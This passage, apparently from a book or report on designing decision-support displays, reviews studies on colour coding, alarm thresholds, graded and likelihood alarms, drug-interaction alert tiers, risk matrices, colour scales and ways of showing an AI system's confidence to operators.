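Designers also use colour to make people feel calm, alert or confident in a system. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023; HMI means human-machine interface) describes an experiment on this. Forty-five people aged 18 to 28, in three groups, sat in a driving simulator for about 30 minutes. The car drove itself along a foggy motorway while they played a game on a phone, and it prompted them four times to take over by braking.

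All three groups heard the same repeated sound, which was the baseline group's only signal. The other two groups also saw lights inside the car and a screen with a drawing of a brake pedal and the word "Brake". The lights and screen were red for one group and blue for the other.

| | Sound only | Red theme | Blue theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the drive (1–5) | 2.82 | 2.96 | 2.79 |
| Trust after the drive (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.53 |
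| Increase in trust | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Urgency of the requests (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.16 | 3.32 |
| Urgency of the light's colour (1–5) | – | 3.92 | 2.07 |
| Average reaction time | 3.23 s | 2.81 s | 3.08 s |

Trust rose about twice as much with the coloured displays, but the colour itself may have had no effect. These displays also gave drivers an instruction and a visual signal. Their lights went off when the automation took back control, so drivers could tell more clearly who was driving. This was useful because the automation intervened in most of the take-overs, yet most participants thought they had handled them alone. Trust rose almost equally with red and blue, which suggests that the light and the instruction mattered more than the colour.

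The difference in trust increases is also less certain than it appears. El Jouhri and colleagues call it significant, with a p-value of 0.016, but they report the same p-values for this comparison as for trust after the drive. Recalculating from their means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant by the usual standard. The questions before and after the drive also differed, so subtracting one score from the other measures change only roughly. The better evidence is that the groups began with similar trust and those with coloured displays trusted the car significantly more afterwards.

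Only the comparison between red and blue provides evidence about hue. Drivers found the red light much more urgent than the blue one, but they rated the requests themselves as about equally urgent. They reacted 0.27 seconds faster with red, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real difference of that size would matter, because a car at 100 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time.

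The experiment was too small to settle this. With 15 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and the difference in reaction time was about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 100 people per group. A larger experiment could also include white light of the same brightness and show the brake instruction to only half of each group, to separate the effects of light, instruction and hue.

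### Does red change judgement by itself?

El Jouhri and colleagues based their expectations on two well-known studies of red. Hill and Barton (2005) examined combat sports at the 2004 Olympics, where officials assigned red or blue clothing at random, and found that contestants in red won more often. Elliot and colleagues (2007) found that people who briefly saw red before a test did worse than those who saw green or a neutral colour. They argued that people associate red with the danger of failing.

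Neither finding has held up well. In 2024, Hill and Barton joined Peperkoorn and Pollet in analysing more than 6,000 combat sports contests, and they found no significant overall advantage for red. Gnambs's 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies on red and mental performance, reported in its title only "limited evidence" for an effect. Small early experiments are more likely to be published if their results are striking, so the first estimates of an effect are often too high.

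Even a real effect might come from what people have learned about red. Chinese stock markets use red for price rises and green for falls, the reverse of the usual American convention. Zhang and Han (2014) gave an intelligence test to Chinese students and stockbrokers. The students did worse with red than with green, while the stockbrokers did better with red. If this result is right, experience at work can reverse an effect that some psychologists had considered partly innate. However, this is one experiment in a field with many failed replications, and it compared two occupations within one country, so it is limited evidence about differences between cultures.

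Experiments with operators also have difficulty separating a colour's effect from its learned meaning. El Jouhri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Friedrich and Vollrath in which people supervising several drones reacted faster to red than to yellow when a situation required quick action. This supports using red for urgent alerts. But the participants had probably seen red used for urgent things all their lives, so the result cannot show that red would speed up people who had learned a different code.

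Experiments on reading from screens give little evidence that hue alone has a large effect. In *The Influence of Color on Visual Search and Subjective Discomfort*, Mertins and Matthews (1987) had people search displays and make decisions for four hours, with display colours of equal brightness. The colours made only small differences to performance, and these did not grow over time. Mertins and Matthews found no support for the common advice to avoid red and blue on screens.

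A designer who wants operators to act quickly can still use red, because most operators have learned what it means. But if the system is for stockbrokers in Shanghai, or for soldiers who read red as "enemy", the designer should test how they interpret it.

### Operators who see colours differently

A colour code also fails if the operator cannot tell the colours apart. In the most common form of colour-vision deficiency, one of the two types of cone (colour-sensing cells in the eye) most sensitive to green and red light is missing or altered, so reds, greens, browns and ambers can look alike. Red-green deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent, and the rates are lower in many other populations. It is more common in men because the genes involved are on the X chromosome, and men have only one copy of it, so a single faulty gene is enough to affect them.

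At a rate of 8%, a team of 10 men chosen at random has a 57% chance of including at least one member with the deficiency. Airlines and armed forces test the colour vision of pilots, but many other users of decision-support systems never take such a test. Military maps mark hostile forces in red and neutral ones in green, the colours that operators with the deficiency are most likely to confuse. They can distinguish blue from yellow much more easily.

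The usual remedy is a second code that carries the same information. In military symbols, this is the shape of the frame. For land units, a rectangle marks a friend, a diamond a hostile, a square a neutral and a four-leaf clover shape an unknown. The Department of Defense recommends that all symbols work on screens without colour, and the army manual calls colour "only a redundant identity indicator" for framed symbols. Medical alarms back up colour with the rate of flashing, which also distinguishes the two priorities that share yellow. In aviation, FlightGlobal notes that warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, so a pilot who misses a red light may still hear a tone.

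If an operator removes the frames or reduces the symbols to dots, the second code disappears and colour is again the only sign of identity. The standard offers a text label for hostile equipment, "ENY", that is readable without colour. An AI system that draws every detection as the same rectangular box, red for threats and green for harmless items, has no second code. The designer could easily add one by giving threats a thicker outline or a different shape, or by writing the category beside the box.

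A colour code can also fail for operators with good colour vision, because colours look different in sunlight, in a dark control room and on different screens. The US Department of Transportation (2013) advises evaluators of aircraft alerts to check, under the expected lighting, that red looks red and that people can reliably tell the colours apart. It adds that the final check sometimes requires the actual flight hardware, because the display technology can change the result.

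## Turning scores into coloured bands and graded alarms

A model's score can take hundreds of values, but a colour code has only a few colours. Designers therefore divide the scores into bands and give each band a colour. Suppose a display uses green for scores below 0.4, amber for 0.4 to 0.7 and red for anything higher. Scores of 0.69 and 0.71 are almost the same, but one is amber and the other red. Scores of 0.71 and 0.99 are both red, although the second item may be much more likely to be a threat.

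Bands are still useful. A nurse with 30 patients can pick out three red ones at a glance, and a ward can agree on a simple rule, such as phoning a doctor about every red patient. How well this works depends largely on the cutoffs between bands.

### Who sets the cuts

A developer, a supplier or the organisation that uses the system chooses the cuts, and each cut implies a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose the score is the true probability of a threat, and red means that staff evacuate the building. At the cut, evacuating and staying should be equally good choices. At a score of 0.7, an evacuation has a 30% chance of being needless and staying has a 70% chance of missing a threat, so the cut belongs there only if a needless evacuation is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a missed threat. Few people would say that about a bomb, but a designer who picks 0.7 because it is a round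 number has made that judgement without noticing. If a missed threat is 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the cut belongs at 0.05.

*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* gives real figures for such a choice. Its model used wearable motion sensor data to detect people getting out of bed, as a hospital might want to do for a frail patient.

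| Alarm threshold | Bed exits detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 92.9% | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 89.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 87.0% | 0.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 removes over four-fifths of the false alarms but more than doubles the missed bed exits, from 5.9% to 13%. The right choice depends on how badly a fall would hurt the patients and how many nurses are on duty, and the model has no information about either.

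Staffing sometimes determines the thresholds between alarm levels. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes a system for detecting industrial faults from vibration, with alarm levels sized to what inspectors could review: 1%, 3% and 9% of production. Its developers then measured how often alarms at each level were correct, so operators could still learn what each level meant.

When a system predicts several outcomes, limiting the total number of alarms can leave some outcomes with none. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might get worse after treatment. When each symptom could trigger an alarm before 10% of treatments, 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm. One way to reduce this to 10% was to set the same threshold, a 41% risk, for every symptom, but this produced no alarms for anxiety and nausea, which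 got worse least often. The alternative was to use different thresholds so that each symptom had an equal share of the alarms.

### How false alerts weaken later ones

When most alerts are false, as they often are with a low threshold, operators respond to later alerts less often or more slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff call a similar problem alert fatigue.

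When people cannot check alarms, some tend to respond to nearly all of them or nearly none. Others tend to match their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, acting on about 60% of alarms if 60% are right. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of correct alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were right, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

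Responding to alarms only as often as they are right wastes information. Suppose two-thirds of alarms are right, misses and false alarms are equally harmful, and the operator has no other evidence. Responding to every alarm gives the right answer 67% of the time, while responding to a random two-thirds of them gives the right answer only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. If only 30% of alarms were right, the operator should ignore them all. Ignoring them becomes dangerous, however, if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

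The evidence from driving is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings about road hazards whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that more false alarms made drivers comply less, but others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

### Alarms that state how likely a threat is

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed likelihood alarms, which use several levels to show how probable an event is. The usual design keeps the low threshold and adds a higher one, so that strong evidence triggers an alarm and weaker evidence triggers only a warning.

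In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the system raised 140 flags, of which 32% were right. Suppose a second threshold divides these flags into high and low levels.

| | Threats | Harmless items | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Low level | 15 | 80 | 16% |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The gain is large for an operator who is short of time. An operator who can open only 70 parcels, and has no way to choose between the flags, would find about 22 threats. With two levels, the same operator could open all 45 high-level parcels and 25 low-level ones, and find about 34.

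An operator who can examine every image gains less from two levels of flag. The best criterion after a flag changes from β = 2.1 to 0.5 for the high level and 5.3 for the low level. With a sensitivity of 2 and equal payoffs, the operator finds about 36 threats instead of 33 and raises about 7 false alarms instead of 8. But if the operator learns to examine only the high-level items, they find about 27 threats, fewer than with a single kind of flag.

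Someone who opens only the high-level parcels saves 95 inspections, 80 of them needless, but misses 20 of the 50 threats, of which 15 have low-level flags and 5 have none. This is worthwhile only if a missed threat is less than 80/15 = 5.3 times as bad as a needless inspection. The name "low" is also misleading, because a threat is 27 times as likely at that level as among unflagged parcels.

Sorkin and colleagues first tested likelihood alarms with only four participants, and found that an alarm with four levels helped them only when their workload was high. In a later experiment, 60 people ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds. Some participants had a green light for good containers and a red one for faulty ones. Others also had an amber light, with a message that the contents were "possibly" faulty. Both systems gave the same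 total number of alerts, but the system with the amber light used red only for its most certain alerts, 88% of which were right. Half the participants with each system could inspect a container before deciding.

The amber light improved both decisions about containers and work on orders. Participants also trusted the system with the amber light more, perhaps because a warning that something is "possibly" wrong does not seem mistaken when nothing turns out to be wrong. Being able to inspect containers improved decisions with either system. It slowed work on orders only for participants without the amber light, presumably because they felt they had to check more of the red alarms.

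Another experiment, at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested whether more alarm levels are better. Sixty students did a similar task with one of four alarm systems and could not check the containers themselves. Three in ten containers were faulty.

| Alarm system | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|
| One alert level, low threshold | 43% |
| One alert level, higher threshold | 69% |
| Two alert levels | 88% red, 29% yellow |
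| Three alert levels | 88% red, 50% amber, 18% yellow |

Compared with the first system, only the three-level alarm and the higher single threshold significantly improved how well students and system together told faulty containers from good ones. Students also missed the fewest faults with the higher single threshold, even though that system itself missed more. Its stated sensitivity implies that it raised no alert for about 8 faults in 30, compared with about 1 in 30 for the low threshold. The students must have ignored many correct alerts from the low-threshold system. Each group had only 15 students, so the study could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit from two levels.

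The number of levels may matter less than having more than one. Shurtleff (1991) asked people to identify shapes as friends or foes with help from alarms of one, four, six or eight levels. People did better with four or eight levels than with one, but results did not differ significantly among the multi-level alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from graded alerts about conflicts between aircraft. However, their levels showed how near the aircraft would come to each other, which is more like urgency than the probability that an alert is right.

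### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. Many systems sort these alerts into tiers by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. A "severe" alert can therefore concern an outcome that will almost certainly not happen to the patient.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared alert records from two hospitals, only one of which displayed alerts in tiers. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

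A figure of exactly 100% needs an explanation, because doctors rarely agree with any warning every time. If the software refused to process such prescriptions, the records would show complete acceptance whatever the doctors thought. The gap would then measure the effect of blocking an order and provide little evidence about colours or labels. The hospitals may also have differed in their patients, training or other software. Thousands of alerts do not solve this problem, because the comparison still has only one hospital of each kind. A better test would randomly assign doctors within one hospital to tiered or plain alerts.

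Other evidence is less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" tier between 2019 and 2021.

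Most of those overrides were probably reasonable. Pharmacists who reviewed some of them made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. About half of the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Labelling such alerts red doesn't fix them, and it teaches doctors that red alerts are usually wrong.

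Suppliers of drug databases usually assign the tiers, and they rate interactions without details of the individual patient. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, experts have not settled how many tiers there should be or what to call them. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe when doctors could easily prescribe another drug. Having an easy alternative is a sensible reason to interrupt a doctor, but using it to rate severity makes "severe" mean something other than the amount of harm.

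Hospitals can also remove a severity tier of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after one medical centre reduced its alerts. This avoids differences between hospitals, but other changes during that period could still have affected the result.

### A risk score for child-welfare calls

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a banded score since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate the risk that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years, and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20.

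Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two bands at the ends of the scale. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, staff see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. In all other cases they see the number. Staff therefore see a score of 10 as a number if the family has a toddler, presumably because the county considers a mistake about a small child more serious.

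When a score rises from 17 to 18, the number disappears, a label takes its place and investigation becomes the preselected decision. Because these changes happen together, a jump in investigations at that point would not show how much the label contributed.

Staff do not always follow the band. From December 2016 to November 2018 they agreed with 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Staff evidently used other information about the families, but the wrong scores may still have influenced some decisions.

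The display once showed the score on a thermometer, which apparently few users found helpful. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reports a survey in which 38% of call screeners had no opinion of the thermometer, and 70% of the rest said it helped little or not at all. The survey measured their opinions, and the thermometer could have affected their decisions without their noticing.

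After the tool was introduced, staff investigated fewer of the lowest-risk reports and more of the highest-risk ones. They had no risk score before, so this change reflects the addition of the model as well as its bands and defaults.

### Coloured risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, usually with green cells in one corner and red cells in the opposite one. Organisations use these grids to decide which risks to reduce first.

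The colours could distort that choice. With the cuts at 0.4 and 0.7, lowering one risk from 0.72 to 0.68 turns it from red to amber. Lowering another from 0.95 to 0.75 leaves it red, although the reduction is five times as large. If both risks would do the same damage and cost the same to reduce, reducing the second is the better choice, but reducing the first makes the chart look better.

Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in two randomised studies. They asked people to choose between reductions in risk, or to say how much they would pay for them, using matrices with and without colour. People tended to value reductions more if they crossed a colour boundary. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The effect was weaker or absent in less numerate people, but a difference between subgroups can easily arise by chance, so this finding needs replicating. If it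 is real, the bias is stronger in the people most likely to use risk matrices, because the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at the University of Cambridge, notes that these are highly numerate people.

The Winton Centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. *Color and Risk Evaluation* allows an exception for matrices that tell people when to act. If an organisation requires staff to reduce every risk above some level, they need to see a sudden change of colour at that level.

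A risk matrix may not help readers even when its colours cause no problems. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* randomly assigned people to read about flood risks in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph, and the matrices were not always better than the paragraph.

### Continuous colour scales

A designer can avoid cuts by letting colour change smoothly with the score, as on a weather map. But a smooth change in the data may not look smooth. On the common rainbow scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, yellow looks much lighter than blue or red, so lightness rises and then falls as the value increases. Equal steps in value look larger in some parts of the scale than in others, and viewers may see boundaries that aren't in the data and miss real differences. The order of the colours is also hard to see without a legend, because green doesn't naturally look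 like more or less than yellow.

Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, measured how much this matters. Their images used colour to show the friction of blood against the artery wall. Dangerous deposits tend to form where friction is low. Twenty-one medical students had to mark all the low-friction areas in images based on real patients. About half saw a rainbow scale, and the others saw one running from red through white to black. Every student saw some images as flat diagrams and others as three-dimensional models that they could rotate.

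Borkin and colleagues report that students found 77% of the areas in the flat diagrams and 56% in the models. Students using the red-black scale found about 47% more areas than those using the rainbow in the flat diagrams, and about 82% more in the models. If the two colour groups were equal in size, students found roughly 62% of the areas with the rainbow and 92% with the red-black scale in the flat diagrams, and roughly 40% and 72% in the models.

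| | Rainbow scale | Red-black scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flat diagram | 62% | 92% |
| Three-dimensional model | 40% | 72% |

The effect of the colour scale is the difference within each row, about 30 percentage points. The gap between the rainbow model and the red-black diagram is 52 points, but that also includes the effect of the diagram's layout, which showed everything at once and needed no rotation. Each colour group had only about ten students, but the differences between the groups were large and statistically significant.

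The students with the rainbow scale did not notice that they had missed more areas, and were about as confident as the others that they had found them all. They finished the flat diagrams in 47 seconds, compared with 65 for the others, because they found fewer areas; the time per area did not differ significantly. Nine of the 10 doctors and researchers interviewed earlier had preferred the rainbow, mainly because they were used to it. They disliked a grey scale because grey images looked to them like raw X-rays.

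The experiment compared two whole scales, so it does not show that the rainbow's hues alone caused the misses. The red-black scale changed colour near the boundary between low and normal friction, which was the distinction the students had to make. The few areas they missed with it in the flat diagrams were mostly small and close to that boundary. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from where the continuous scale changed colour, and a red-black scale centred on another value would probably have helped less.

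## Showing how confident the system is

A designer can also show the operator the score itself, for example as "90% confident". Most operators will take this to mean that about nine in ten such outputs are right. If 100 outputs are marked "90%" and only 60 are right, the system is overconfident, and operators who read its display correctly will trust it too much.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the outputs marked "90%" are right, and about 60% of those marked "60%". Researchers often measure the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group outputs with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

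ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a system marks 100 outputs "90%", of which 60 are right, and another 100 outputs "60%", of which 90 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.3, which is very poor. But the system's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so anyone who compared only the averages would think it perfectly calibrated.

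Calibration also depends on how common threats are where the system is used. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 threats, 32% of flags were right, so a display that printed "32%" beside each flag would be well calibrated. In a mailroom with only 10 threats per 1,000 items, the same system would flag 9 threats and 99 harmless items. Only 8% of its flags would be right, but the display would still print "32%", overstating the chance of a threat about fourfold.

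### From average reliability to single outputs

Operators can learn a system's average reliability from a manual. Showing the system's confidence in each output is more useful, provided that confidence tends to be higher when the output is right. A system that is right 75% of the time and marks every output "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but its marks do not help the operator decide which outputs to check.

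McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who had automated advice about ice on their aircraft. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence, updated for each case, while others learned only its overall reliability. Pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

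That strategy was sensible in this experiment, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. If there were two possible answers and both confidence levels were equally common, a pilot who followed all the advice would be right 57% of the time. A pilot who followed the high-confidence advice but did the opposite of the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time.

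Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways of displaying the reliability of an automated aid for combat identification, the task of telling friend from foe.

Tatasciore and colleagues asked whether confidence information helps more when operators can also see how the system reached its advice. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. The system's recommendation was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, a detailed display showed which conditions, such as rain, the system had taken into account and how it had scored each vehicle. About half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

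With the detailed display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and found the work easier, but they did not catch more of the wrong advice. The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, whichever display the students had. But students did use the labels, because when the system was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more advice, both right and wrong, took longer and reported a higher workload. They did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

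These labels could not have helped much. Even the "somewhat" confident advice was right more often than not, so a student with no other evidence should have followed all of it. Students who had their own evidence could gain a little by requiring stronger evidence to reject "highly" confident advice than to reject "somewhat" confident advice. With a sensitivity of 2, equal payoffs and the best criterion for each label, a student would choose the right vehicle 88.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% without labels. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain, and its result is weak evidence against labels that separate good advice from bad as sharply as McGuirl and Sarter's did.

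Other experiments have also found no benefit. Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) had people judge whether images contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that showed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some confidence labels did not fit the advice. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles its label fitted the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on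 the other five it was "medium".

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence label matched the quality of its answer, but by only 2 points where right answers were marked "low" and wrong ones "high". Much of the difference came from people not adopting right answers marked "low". Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for people who had first answered wrongly and then received right advice. Values above 1 mean that staying wrong was more common than correcting the mistake. The index was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low. Wrong advice with high confidence also misled people, but most of the few who had started with the right answer kept it. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of such puzzles.

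Calibration describes many outputs together, but Fregosi and colleagues judge each output separately. Even a perfectly calibrated system gets one in ten of its "90%" outputs wrong, and they would count each of those as miscalibrated. Everyone in their experiment saw both labels that fitted the answers and labels that did not, so it does not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. The "high" and "low" labels fitted on only 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, but people followed them anyway. Anyone who does so will score better on the puzzles where the label fits. No group worked without labels, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been better off with none.

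Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared underconfident, well-calibrated and overconfident AI systems. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with AI advice and a confidence percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group, with individual scores within 15 points of that average. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning whether they or the AI had been right. In the second, another 126 people got feedback during practice, and the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

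| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning or feedback** | | | |
| Recognised that the confidence was off | 29% | – | 26% |
| Rate of underreliance | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Rate of overreliance | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **Warning and feedback** | | | |
| Recognised that the confidence was off | 76% | – | 74% |
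| Rate of underreliance | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Rate of overreliance | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without help, only about a quarter of people noticed a mismatch of 10 points, which lowered their accuracy by around 5 points. With help, most people recognised the mismatch but did not make significantly better decisions. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, as intended, but also rejected right advice more often. Their trust fell in both the AI's confidence and its predictions, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

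The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A person who took the example literally would have subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% and concluded that it was right 60% of the time, which is worse than the 65% that people managed alone. But the wording cannot explain the result in the other group, whose warning described an AI that showed 70% confidence and was right 90% of the time. That example should have made people accept more advice, yet they did not do so to any significant extent. People may distrust an AI whose stated confidence is wrong in either direction. Everyone who received the warning also received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

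Li and colleagues defined calibration only by averages, so their "well-calibrated" AI could still have been wrong about individual photographs, like the system with an average of 75% described above. Their result is still the better evidence that overstating or understating confidence does harm, because the groups differed in little except the confidence figures.

However, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people sometimes decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This fits the evidence on "sluggish beta", because people who adjust too little to good advice would adjust more if the advice looked stronger. But the exaggeration has to match the error it corrects, and the same display would mislead operators who already gave the advice enough weight. As Fregosi and colleagues warn, it could also make them follow wrong advice when the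 stakes are high.

### The operator's own confidence

Operators also have confidence in their own judgement, and the confidence a system shows can change it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), including three of the researchers behind the photograph experiments, studied this in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 people to use details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. They stated their confidence in each prediction, and when working with the AI they did so before seeing its prediction. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%.

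While people worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's. It stayed closer afterwards, though the effect weakened. Some people became more confident and others less. Immediate feedback on whether they were right reduced the effect. The effect did not differ significantly whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made it alone while they watched.

This alignment is a problem when the AI is better at the task than the operator. People in this experiment were right only 64% of the time without the AI's help, so someone whose confidence rose from 75% to 80% became more overconfident. About three-quarters of the participants were in a similar position. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorer calibration rejected more of its correct advice, and the final decisions were somewhat less accurate. A confident system could therefore make operators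 surer of themselves and so less willing to accept its advice. These correlations were weak, though, and other differences between people could explain them.

Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's in the stage where its confidence figures appeared, which favours the researchers' explanation. But every participant saw those figures, and a group that saw the predictions without them would have tested the explanation better by showing how people's confidence changed with practice alone.

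The finding matters for software that compares the operator's confidence with the model's and uses the answer held with more confidence. If operators copy the model's confidence, the two figures no longer carry separate information, and comparing them doesn't show who is more likely to be right.

### Words, numbers and traffic lights

A designer who has good confidence figures must still choose how to display them. Words are quick to read but vague. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. Training can teach people what the words mean. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, told students what "highly" and "somewhat" stood for. Percentages are more precise, although many people find probabilities hard to interpret. A row of ten dots with eight filled in shows 80% in a form that people can count.

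In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared numbers with colours as ways of showing an AI's confidence. In their online experiment, 104 people played customer-service staff who had to choose the right reply to each of ten emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed either a decimal number or a traffic light beside each. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

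| AI's scores for its top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | Just over 80% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues plausibly suggest that a yellow traffic light above a red one made the wrong reply look clearly better, while two yellow lights showed people that they had to choose for themselves. With numbers, one reply nearly always scores higher, even if only slightly.

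This explanation fits the results for numbers less well. If people had used the size of the gap between the scores, they should have questioned the AI more when the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, but they made more mistakes on that email. The emails also differed in difficulty, and the group that saw numbers did better on another email where the AI's first choice was right. Two emails are too few to decide between the formats.

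Designers can also show the system's confidence by changing the size, colour, sharpness or transparency of the mark itself. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, tested size, colour saturation and transparency with 147 people, who chose moves in scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football game. Size had the most effect on their trust in the AI and on their confidence in their decisions. Among people with negative attitudes to AI, 58% trusted it more when they could see its uncertainty. Greater trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable, and the researchers measured whether people changed their decisions, not whether they made better ones.

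People also find some visual codes for uncertainty more intuitive than others. In a 2012 study by MacEachren and colleagues, fuzziness was the most intuitive, followed by location, colour value (how light or dark a colour is), arrangement, size and transparency. But an intuitive code can still be a poor choice for an alert. A blurred or faint box round a possible threat suggests doubt but is harder to see, so the operator may overlook the items that most need human judgement.

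### Uncertain targets in augmented reality

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) avoided this problem by keeping the box sharp and adding a separate display above it. Soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also looking out for civilians in nearby windows. In one block of trials, they saw only a plain box round the figure. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the system's estimate, from "100% friendly" when empty to "100% enemy" when full, with a half-filled bar meaning that the system could not tell.

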